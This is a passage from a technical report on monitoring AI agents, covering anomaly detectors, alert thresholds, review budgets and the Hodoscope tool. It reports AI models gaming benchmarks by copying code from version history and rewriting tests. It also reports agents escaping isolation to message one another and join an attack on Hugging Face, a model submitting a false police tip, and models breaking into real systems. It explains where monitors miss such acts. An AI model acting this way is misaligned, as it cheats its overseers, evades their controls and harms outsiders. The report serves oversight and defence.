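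The final version also has more layers and uses its own ensemble. It scores each point 50 times, each time with a different random sample of normal points and features as context, and averages the results. On ADBench, its average rank of 4.02 was the best of 12 methods. Ding and colleagues' tests don't show a significant advantage over the three strongest baselines, although they say it significantly outperformed all of them.

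| Baseline | p-value, ADBench | p-value, all three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-OD (a pretrained network adapted to find outliers) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| DTE-NP | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| k nearest neighbours | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| FoMo-0D | 0.01 | <0.01 |
| Isolation Forest | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The last column adds two new benchmarks, for a total of about 1,500 datasets. With that many, if OutFormer had a sizeable advantage in AUROC over DTE-NP, it should have been easy to detect, but the two had almost the same average rank (5.06 for OutFormer and 5.04 for DTE-NP). The figures for k nearest neighbours are averages over five settings, so an operator who picked one of those settings at random could expect similar results.

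OutFormer does better when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, significantly beating every baseline over the combined datasets. On ADBench alone, its leads over DTE-NP (p = 0.09) and FoMo-0D (p = 0.06) were still not significant.

### Supplying normal runs as context

Both pretrained detectors were designed, trained and tested for contexts that contain only normal data, so an operator needs a set of reviewed good runs to use as the context. A context drawn from Naagarajan and Streif's raw logs, for example, would have consisted mostly of failures. Even a few dozen copied fixes in the context could make the next one look normal, because it would resemble them.

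The reviewed runs also give the operator some influence over the scores. The hosting company would accept copied fixes into its context and the maintainer would leave them out, so the same network could give the same new run a low score for the company and a high score for the maintainer. The same is true of a one-class or neighbour-based detector if the operator trains it on reviewed runs.

OutFormer accepts at most 100 features at a time, and an embedding of a trajectory usually has several hundred numbers. If an operator records 400 features and only one reveals the failure, that feature will appear in about a quarter of the 50 random samples of features. Averaging over all 50 then dilutes the signal, just as averaging four detectors did when only one of them read the history commands. Cutting the features to 100 or fewer would avoid this, but the operator has to know which ones to keep.

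Agent logs also contain categories, such as tool names, but none of OutFormer's artificial datasets did. Ding and colleagues tested OutFormer on seven tables with many categories, turning each category into a column of zeros and ones, and it beat Isolation Forest on five. They still list artificial data with categories as a priority for future work.

Shen et al. and Ding et al. evaluated their detectors on tables, not agent trajectories, so it is uncertain how well either would rank agent failures. Pretraining alone is not a reason for confidence, since the pretrained models in *TSB-AutoAD*, built for forecasting and language rather than for finding outliers, ranked just below random choice. An operator with a clean set of good runs could reasonably add OutFormer to the pool, but should also add k nearest neighbours on the same features. If the two rank new runs in nearly the same order,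 the pretrained network adds little.

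## Setting the alert threshold and spending a small review budget

Averaging 24 detectors or running OutFormer produces only a list of scores, so the operator still has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alert. The operator can control the false alarm rate using good runs alone, because it depends only on how such runs score. Precision and recall also depend on the failures, so measuring them requires people to review runs, and most operators can review only a tiny share.

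### Thresholds from good runs alone

The simplest threshold is a quantile of good runs' scores, as in the leap-day example. With 500 good runs held out of training, a threshold that five of them exceed should give a false alarm rate of about 1%. An older rule, which *FourStat* (2026) traces to Shewhart in 1930, flags any score more than k standard deviations above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, k = 2.33 also gives 1%. But anomaly scores often have a long upper tail, and if they were exponentially distributed, the same rule would flag 3.6% of good runs.

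A quantile can't reach very low rates without a lot of data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only half a run in 500 should exceed the threshold. Extreme-value theory fills the gap by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. Dutch statisticians used the same theory after the flood of 1953 to work out how high dikes should be. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use it to set alert thresholds. They choose a high starting level t and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed it. The fit gives a scale σ and a shape γ, where a larger γ means a heavier tail. For a target false alarm rate q,

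threshold ≈ t + (σ/γ)[(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1],

where n is the number of runs and N is the number that score above t.

Suppose 40 of 2,000 good runs score above t = 3, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. For a 1% rate, qn/N is 20/40 and the threshold is 3.36. For 0.1%, qn/N is 2/40 and the threshold is 4.75.

An extreme-value fit needs enough high scores. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) models the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them, so it needs at least 1,500 observations. With fewer, it uses a quantile as the threshold instead.

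A fitted threshold can also miss its target false alarm rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) reports the rates that such thresholds achieved on seven tabular datasets. With a 1% target, the five datasets with 16 features or fewer had false alarm rates of 0.96% to 1.14%, but one with 64 features had 4.1%. With a 0.1% target, that dataset had 1.2%, twelve times the target. The paper attributes this to its density model fitting badly in many dimensions. The thresholds were also set on the detector's own training data, which a detector tends to score as too normal, so using separate normal data would probably have helped. Trajectory embeddings with several hundred dimensions are likely to have the same problem.

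A conformal p-value avoids fitting a curve and comes with a guarantee. The operator sets aside n good runs as a calibration set, scores them, and computes for each new run

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If four of 99 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, p is 5/100 = 0.05. The monitor raises an alert when p is at most α, the false alarm rate the operator will accept.

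Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) state in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that if a new run is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, it raises an alert with probability at most α. This holds for any detector, because a new normal run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking with the n calibration runs. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% false alarm rate needs at least 99 calibration runs and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

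A monitor that scores every step should set its alert threshold using the highest step score from each calibration run, because longer runs have more chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if each normal step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alert, a run of ten steps has a 40% chance of a false alarm and a run of twenty has a 64% chance.

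### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an operator with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms indefinitely. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% target, about one operator in twenty would have an actual false alarm rate above 9%.

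A stricter threshold protects against bad luck. Gao picks the threshold so that the true rate is below α with 95% confidence, which requires at least

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − α)

independent normal cases. That is 29 for a 10% rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In one of Gao's tests, on web tasks, only 23 normal cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alerts. Gao points out that the resulting false alarm rate of zero is no sign of success.

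The guarantee also doesn't cover recall. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) tested three log detectors trained only on successful agent runs, with conformal thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate. Each cell gives the share of successful runs flagged, then the share of failed runs flagged.

| Benchmark | DeepLog | LogBERT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 7.4% / 18.3% | 6.4% / 8.2% | 11.1% / 40.5% |
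| τ²-Bench | 12.0% / 55.9% | 9.7% / 10.5% | 8.7% / 100% |
| SkillsBench | 10.3% / 28.0% | 10.0% / 15.4% | 9.9% / 100% |
| TerminalBench | 8.0% / 20.7% | 9.7% / 10.5% | 6.9% / 100% |

All the false alarm rates are roughly 10%, but recall ranges from 8% to 100%. On two benchmarks, LogBERT flagged failed runs barely more often than successful ones. PCA, which measures how badly a simple linear model reconstructs a run's activity counts, caught every failure on three benchmarks. Its alerts came in the last 4% to 8% of the run on average, so they can prompt a review afterward but usually come too late to stop the agent.

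### When the agent changes or the calibration set contains failures

New tasks can break the guarantee because their runs come from a different distribution than the calibration runs. Gao tested this on AgentDojo with monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool result. The calibration and test sets used different user tasks. Each case was a set of up to ten attempts at one task, and an alert on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, even the 18.7% rate would have had only a 0.17% chance of occurring.

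A monitor's false alarm rate can also be acceptable on average but too high on one kind of task. At the 5% threshold, one of Gao's monitors had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack.

Monitors for robots have the same limitation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar tasks and notes that the guarantee holds only approximately on unseen ones. An operator who changes the model, the tools or the tasks should therefore collect new good runs and recalibrate. If alerts rise suddenly after a change, the cause may be an outdated threshold or real failures, and the quickest way to tell is to read a random sample of the new alerts.

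Unnoticed failures in the calibration set usually make the monitor raise too few alerts. Suppose a perfect detector scores every failure above every normal run, but 20 of the 1,000 calibration runs are failures that nobody noticed. At a 1% target, the monitor flags a new run only if at most nine calibration runs score at least as high. A new failure is equally likely to hold any rank among the 21 failures, counting itself, so its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10/21, or 48%. The monitor therefore misses about half of new failures.

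Bashari and colleagues compared ways to clean the calibration set. The table shows their results, averaged over six image datasets, with a 1% target and a calibration set containing 3% outliers.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Remove the top 3% without reviewing them | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Review the top 50 and remove the confirmed outliers | 1.0% | 1.52 |
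| Review a random 50 and calibrate only on the normal ones | 0% | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (requires all the labels) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Removing the top-scoring runs without review also removes unusual but normal data, so false alarms rise well above the target. Reviewing 50 of the top-scoring runs gave nearly the same result as perfect labels. Reviewing 50 random runs was useless for this purpose because a p-value from 50 runs can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%.

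This approach works when the detector gives most failures high scores. If unnoticed failures score lower than normal runs, as some hijacked runs might, they can lower the threshold and increase false alarms. Reviewing only the 50 highest-scoring runs would not find these failures.

### From a false alarm rate to an alert budget

If failures are rare, most alerts will be false even at a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day and five of them are failures. A monitor with 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches three failures. It also flags 1% of the 9,995 normal runs, or about 100. Precision is 3/103, or 2.9%. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would spend more than eight and a half hours a day to find three failures. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.03%.

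Operators can instead start from the number of alerts they have time to read. If they can read 20 a day, they can set the threshold at the score that 20 in 10,000 recent runs exceed, which is the 99.8% quantile. This requires no labels and no set of good runs. Recall will probably be lower at the higher threshold. If it falls to 40%, two of the 20 alerts are real failures and 18 are false alarms, a precision of 10%.

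The operator could also skip the threshold and read the 20 highest-scoring runs each day. That keeps the workload constant, but it would hide an attack that affected 200 runs in one day, which a fixed threshold would show as a jump in alerts. The operator can do both by counting the runs above a fixed threshold and reading the top 20.

Another option is to limit the share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m runs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and flags the k runs with the smallest p-values. Here q is the acceptable share of false alerts. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the average share of false alerts at or below q, even though the p-values are not independent because they all depend on one calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*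 (2024) also explains this dependence.

The procedure needs a lot of data when failures are rare. To flag three of 10,000 runs with q = 0.5, all three must have p-values of at most 0.5 × 3/10,000 = 0.00015. P-values that small require at least 6,666 good calibration runs, and with exactly that many, each of the three runs would have to score higher than every calibration run.

### One threshold for several kinds of task

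A single threshold can be too strict for one kind of task and too loose for another, as Gao's Slack result shows. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration* (Mkrtchian, 2026) studied this problem with recordings of machines. Each machine had 990 normal recordings from one setting and only ten from another. The test recordings did not indicate their setting, and the same threshold had to work for both. An agent operator with a thousand good refund runs and ten good runs of a new kind of task is in a similar position.

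Mkrtchian replaces each raw score with its quantile among normal recordings from the same setting. Because ten recordings give a rough quantile, the method can mix it with the quantile among all recordings:

c = (n_g c_g + m c_all)/(n_g + m),

where n_g is the number of normal recordings in setting g, c_g and c_all are the two quantiles, and m controls the mixing. Suppose a recording scores higher than 50% of the ten and higher than 95% of all 1,000. With m = 0 its calibrated score is 0.50, with m = 10 it is 0.725, and with m = 100 it is 0.91. The software guesses the setting of a new recording from its nearest normal recordings.

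At a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, calibration with m = 0 reduced the average gap between the two settings' false alarm rates from 31 to 16 percentage points across 15 machines. On the seven machines that Mkrtchian used for development, the gap grew. Even with this calibration, the overall false alarm rate was about 21% instead of 10%, because the test recordings differed from the training ones.

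Mkrtchian also used calibration to choose among detectors without labels, preferring the candidate whose normal scores were most alike in the two settings. On the 2025 challenge data, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the official accuracy score across 45 candidates. Results on labeled recordings of other machines had a correlation of only 0.06 with that score.

The result was weaker in other years. On an expanded set of 51 candidates, the correlation was 0.81 for 2025, 0.54 for 2023 and −0.10 for 2024, and only the 2025 figure was clearly different from zero after Mkrtchian grouped related candidates. In 2023 and 2024, always using m = 0 did slightly better than choosing by the rule. In three of five tests, the rule also selected a detector that scores everything alike and detects nothing, so Mkrtchian used labels from other machines to exclude the worst candidates first.

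For an agent operator, the calibration is more promising than the selection rule. Converting scores to quantiles within each kind of task is easy, since the operator usually knows which task a run belongs to. But ten good runs can't support a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, so a new kind of task needs more runs before its threshold is useful.

### Which runs to review

Few automated methods in *TSB-AutoAD* beat labeling part of the data and picking the detector that did best on that part. How an operator chooses runs to review affects what they can learn from the reviews.

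| Runs reviewed | What the labels estimate without bias | What they can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all runs | Base rate, false alarm rate, precision and recall | Nothing is ruled out, but rare failures make the estimates very uncertain |
| A monitor's top-ranked runs, or a random sample of them | Precision at that cutoff | Base rate and recall |
| All runs that only one of two monitors flags, or a random sample of them | How many more failures one monitor catches than the other | Either monitor's precision or recall |

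The most efficient way to compare two monitors is to review only the runs on which they disagree. Suppose monitors A and B each flag 100 runs, with 70 runs in common. The operator reads the 30 that only A flags and finds six failures, then reads the 30 that only B flags and finds two. A caught four more failures, so its precision is 4 percentage points higher. The operator doesn't need to read the 70 shared alerts for this comparison because they affect both monitors' precision equally.

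Reading all the alerts also gives the ratio of the two monitors' recalls. If A's alerts contain 12 failures and B's contain 8, A's recall is 1.5 times B's, however many failures both missed. The recalls themselves remain unknown, and could be 60% and 40%, or 6% and 4%.

An operator can combine reviews of top-ranked and random runs by weighting each review by the number of runs it represents. If a reviewer reads the top 20 of 10,000 runs and a random 20 of the other 9,980, each random review represents 499 runs. The weighting removes the bias from over-sampling top-ranked runs, but a single failure among the random 20 would raise the estimated number of missed failures from zero to 499. The estimate is therefore nearly useless until the random sample is much larger.

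### Setting a threshold with five labels

Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, tested how much a few reviews improve the threshold of a time-series detector. They used simulated recordings of a car's powertrain and retrained the detector as data accumulated over 28 days. They set the label-free threshold at the highest score in a validation set that included anomalies. As the set grew, its highest score rose, and F1 fell from 0.16 on day 1 to 0.04 on day 28. The best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.68 that day.

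After days 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28, an expert labeled one, five or ten recordings, and the software searched for the threshold that best fitted all the labels so far. The researchers compared four ways to choose the recordings: at random, by highest anomaly score, by score nearest the threshold, and by their own dissimilarity-based query strategy (DQS). DQS picks recordings whose anomaly scores follow a different pattern over time from those already labeled. It measures the difference with dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences even if they differ in length or speed.

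The table gives F1 on day 28. In the last column, each label had a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Recordings labeled | 5 labels | 25 labels | 50 labels | 50 labels, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Highest scores | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Nearest the threshold | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| DQS | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

By day 28, every strategy beat the label-free threshold, which scored 0.04, even with wrong labels. DQS was clearly best with five labels. With 50 correct labels, random choice did best, but the standard deviations were 0.23 for DQS and 0.15 for random choice, so the order could easily change. Noise probably also explains why DQS did better with wrong labels than with correct ones.

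Wrong labels do the most harm when the recordings to review are chosen at random. Most of those recordings are normal, so most wrong labels mark a normal recording as an anomaly, and a few of these false anomalies can outnumber the real ones. People reviewing agents face the same risk when misbehaviour is subtle. Having a second person check every reported failure would catch most of these mistakes, and it would take little time because there are few reports.

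DQS needs only a sequence of scores for each run, so it could work for monitors that score every step of a trajectory. Correia and colleagues tested it on one simulated dataset with one detector, not on agents. The labels it collects help set a threshold, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to measure the monitor's precision afterwards.

### What a handful of reviews can show

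Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random runs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n random runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

For the agent with 10,000 runs a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures a day. At the true rate of five a day, a review of 300 random runs would find no failures 86% of the time. Reviewers would need to check about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

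Recall is just as uncertain when there are few known failures. If a monitor catches eight of ten known failures, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 44% to 97%. A monitor with 44% recall would catch eight or more of ten about 2.5% of the time, and one with 97% recall would catch eight or fewer about as often. If the monitor catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

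*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty when choosing a threshold for a robot monitor. It uses exact binomial probabilities to check missed failures and false alarms on labeled runs. If no threshold passes both checks, the method sets none. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80% requires at least 14 failures. With only 14, the monitor must catch them all, which a monitor with 80% recall would do about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

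These intervals assume that the known failures are a random sample of all failures, but they are usually the ones that a user reported or an earlier monitor flagged. A monitor might catch every failure of those kinds and miss every failure that no one complains about. More reports of the same kinds would then narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### How many reviews it takes to compare two monitors

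To compare precision, an operator reads a random sample of alerts from each monitor. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of alerts needed from each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two precisions.

| Precision of the two monitors | Alerts to read from each |
|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
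| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 30% and 50% | 90 |

An operator who reads 20 alerts a day, ten from each monitor, would need about 20 days to tell a precision of 10% from one of 20%. If the monitors share many alerts, reading only the ones they don't share takes less time.

Comparing all 24 monitors at once also tends to overstate the precision of whichever scores best. Suppose they all have a precision of 10% and the operator reads 50 alerts from each. The top scorer will typically have about nine real failures among its 50 alerts, or 18%, by luck alone. The operator should therefore use the first reviews to shorten the list and then measure the remaining monitors on new alerts.

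Comparing monitors on recall takes far more reviewing than comparing them on precision, because only failures count towards recall. Telling a recall of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 failures if the two monitors' misses are unrelated, or about 40 if the better monitor catches everything the other does. At five failures in 10,000 runs, a reviewer would have to read about 160,000 random runs to find 80 failures, or 80,000 to find 40. The precision comparison between 10% and 20% took 400 reviews. Tools such as Hodoscope aim to reduce the reading, but a sample that favours suspicious runs can't give an unbiased estimate of recall unless the operator knows how likely each run was to be included.

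An operator with 20 reviews a day could use 15 for alerts, starting with those that only one of the two best monitors raises, and five for random runs. After 60 days, the 900 reviewed alerts would probably show which monitor finds more of the failures that either can detect. The 300 random reviews would reveal a common failure that both monitors miss, such as one affecting 2% of runs, but probably not one affecting five runs a day.

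## Finding misbehaviour that nobody has described

Reviewers who read runs at random spend most of their time on ordinary ones. Starting with behaviour that is common in one group of runs and rare in others can be faster. If one coding model often reads the version history and 14 others rarely do on the same tasks, reviewers should find out why. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, published in April 2026, to point reviewers to differences like this.

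Hodoscope needs no labels or description of the failure, but it needs at least two groups to compare, such as two models on the same tasks or one model on two kinds of task. It can find a cheat that one model repeats hundreds of times, provided the other models rarely use it. Isolation Forest may score those runs as normal, because it gives high scores to runs that few others resemble, and the cheating runs resemble one another.

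### From an action to a point on a map

Hodoscope works on single actions, meaning one tool call and its result.

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely purpose.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places every action on a two-dimensional map, keeping similar actions close together.
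4. The software estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups.
6. It ranks the actions for a person to review.

The summaries leave out the names of files, libraries and functions. In the leap-day run, the `git show` step might become "Displayed an earlier code change / For seeing how the code was modified". The same step by an agent working on a payroll program would get almost the same summary, so the two steps would be close together. With the raw text, they might be far apart because the projects use different words.

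If one group has many more actions than another, it can dominate the layout of the map. To prevent this, Hodoscope adds copies of the smaller groups' actions, with slight random shifts, when it draws the map. It discards the copies before estimating densities. Most of the cost comes from the summaries, which take one language model call per action. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

### Subtracting the other groups

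To estimate density, the software places a small bell-shaped bump on each action and averages the bumps, so the estimate is high where many actions lie close together. If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p and there are K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p), summed over the other groups g′.

Suppose an operator compares models A, B and C. The densities here are invented.

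| Part of the map | A | B | C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source files | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Reading version history | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Writing documentation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Model A reads source files more often than version history, but so do the other models, and the difference is zero. Hodoscope colours the history region red, and the reviewer can click any point there to read the original action.

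A reviewer who prefers a fixed reading order can use a ranking instead. The ranking begins with the action that has the largest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest

score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where xᵢ is the action's position and the minimum runs over the actions j already chosen. The weight w rescales positive differences to between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones to between 0 and 0.1.

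Multiplying by distance keeps the reviewer from reading nearly the same action twenty times. Once the list contains one history command, another with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.1 scores only 0.1. An action from a different distinctive cluster, with a weight of 0.5 and a distance of 2, scores 1 and is listed next.

### What it found on three benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues found a new flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite a software library after most of its code has been removed. The removed code was still in the version history. When they compared 15 models, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of history commands. They read a few of these commands and saw that the agent was finding the original code and copying it. The maintainers then removed the history and tested the models again.

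| Model | Score before the fix | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All ten scores are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. A drop of two tasks could partly be chance. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because its running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

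Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0, but copying from version history was already a known trick on SWE-bench. An operator who had already written a rule to detect it there could have caught it on Commit0 too. The case therefore shows that Hodoscope can find an unreported flaw, but not that it can find an unfamiliar kind of cheating.

The other two cases were rediscoveries of known misbehaviour. On SWE-bench, the researchers compared 4,006 actions by iQuest-Coder-V1 with 7,853 by four other models. Only 79 of iQuest's actions used `git log`, but they formed a visible cluster. On ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks agents can pass only by cheating, the researchers compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on the original, solvable tasks. They found several ways of cheating, including rewritten tests and code that handled one test as a special case.

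Each discovery took less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions. However, Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. A reviewer new to the data might need longer.

### How much reading it saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote a strict rule for each benchmark to identify clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that matched the rule. The table gives averages over ten random halves of the data.

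| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without subtracting other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| By distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with labels | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

With Hodoscope, a reader found a confirmed issue within about four actions on every benchmark, 6 to 23 times fewer than with random sampling. The reduction was greatest on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of the actions matched the rule. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched it, so someone reading actions at random would soon have found one too.

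Hodoscope's central idea is to subtract the other groups, but this made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench. On Commit0, the history commands were so common that a reviewer could have found them by starting with the densest part of MiniMax-M2.5's own map. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. The choice of language models mattered little, so an operator could probably use cheap ones.

On all three benchmarks, reading actions chosen only for being far apart found misbehaviour more slowly than reading actions at random. This suggests that variety is not a reliable sign of misbehaviour, because a large set of agent actions contains many that are odd but harmless.

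These counts hold only if the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight. That is optimistic for a `git log` command, which Claude Opus 4.6 had called routine. The reviewer might also get few chances to spot it. On average, 5.6 of the first 20 actions matched the rule on Commit0, but only 1.2 did on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench.

The counts also cover only the group that contains the misbehaviour. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 was cheating might have to read the top action from each, which is still only 15 actions.

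### A comparison with HDBSCAN

Zhong and colleagues also ran HDBSCAN, the clustering method they had tuned with labels, on the same groups. They clustered the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly each one fitted those clusters.

Even with the tuning, HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, and on SWE-bench it did worse than random. Its ranking doesn't distinguish an unusual action that occurs once from one that the target group repeats. Hodoscope ranks the repeated action first because the target group is dense around it and the other groups are not.

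The result shows that a detector designed to find the wrong kind of pattern may perform poorly even when the operator knows exactly which setting works best. Other detectors might still work. Zhong and colleagues didn't test Isolation Forest or a one-class detector with the other groups as its normal data, and an operator could easily add both.

Favouring repeated behaviour can also miss serious failures that happen only once. Other failures are hard to detect because every group shares them or because each step looks harmless. Recent incidents illustrate all three problems. The comparison groups suggested below are this report's own analysis, based on accounts of those incidents, and nobody has tested them on deployed monitors.

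### Misbehaviour that most agents share

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

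Whether joining the attack was unusual depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began | Over 90% |
| All agents that used the board | About 58% |
| All agents in the experiment, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |

A monitor that compared each agent with others on the board would have treated the attack as normal, and might have flagged the few agents that didn't take part. A consensus metric fails similarly when most candidates share an error. Hodoscope would have the same difficulty if the operator compared several models that all joined in. For example, if the attack had a density of 0.30 in every group, the difference between groups would be zero.

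Comparing the agents that used the board with all the others would have made the attack stand out, but OpenAI would have needed to know about the board to form those groups. It could instead have grouped the agents by task. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake, so OpenAI could have put the tasks on which no agent made progress in one group and the rest in another. This is close to the comparison that worked on ImpossibleBench.

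Older runs are another possible baseline if they predate the misbehaviour, which can be hard to ensure. Wijk and colleagues cite OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so a baseline from June could have included such messages as normal behaviour. A safer baseline would come from runs in which each agent had its own copy of the software repository and couldn't reach the other agents.

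With a fixed alert threshold based on those isolated runs, 700 agents joining an attack at once would cause a sudden rise in alerts.

### Misbehaviour that happens once

The opposite problem arose in a test by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police, and the model submitted a false tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

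Nobody noticed the false tip Claude sent to the police for more than two months. Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that their website had marked it as spam. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

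A single action barely changes a density map. Suppose 4,006 actions, as in the SWE-bench group, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Each action adds a small bump to the map, and Hodoscope's formula gives a bump width of about 0.2. A lone action adds about 0.001 to the density at its own position, while 79 nearly identical actions add about 0.08, close to the map's average density.

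A lone action still has some chance of being chosen, because the reading order also favours actions far from those already chosen. But its weight would be barely above 0.1, compared with 1 for the most distinctive cluster, so it would have to be about ten times as far away to get the same score. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and suggest that finding it would take extra assumptions or targeted supervision.

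One such assumption is that actions that affect outsiders should be treated separately. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and 500 of them submit something to a live website. A reviewer who spends a minute on each could read all 500 in a little over eight hours. A detector could also compare each submission with the other 499, and a statement to the police would probably stand out more among newsletter sign-ups and search queries than among a million clicks.

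The operator would have to decide that submissions matter more than clicks, but would not have to imagine a false murder tip in advance. Like the hosting company and the benchmark maintainer, the operator would base that decision on their own knowledge rather than on the logs.

Anthropic used a similarly broad criterion to investigate Claude models that had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, it reported a search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

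In a set of 481 million transcripts with four incidents, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would raise nearly five million false alerts. That is about half as many transcripts as the initial scan passed on, but too many for people to read, so a language model would have to do most of the reviewing in either case.

Even a good search will miss incidents in logs it doesn't cover. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because Anthropic had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. For rare events, checking that the monitor receives every run may matter as much as choosing its detector.

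### Harmful acts made of ordinary steps

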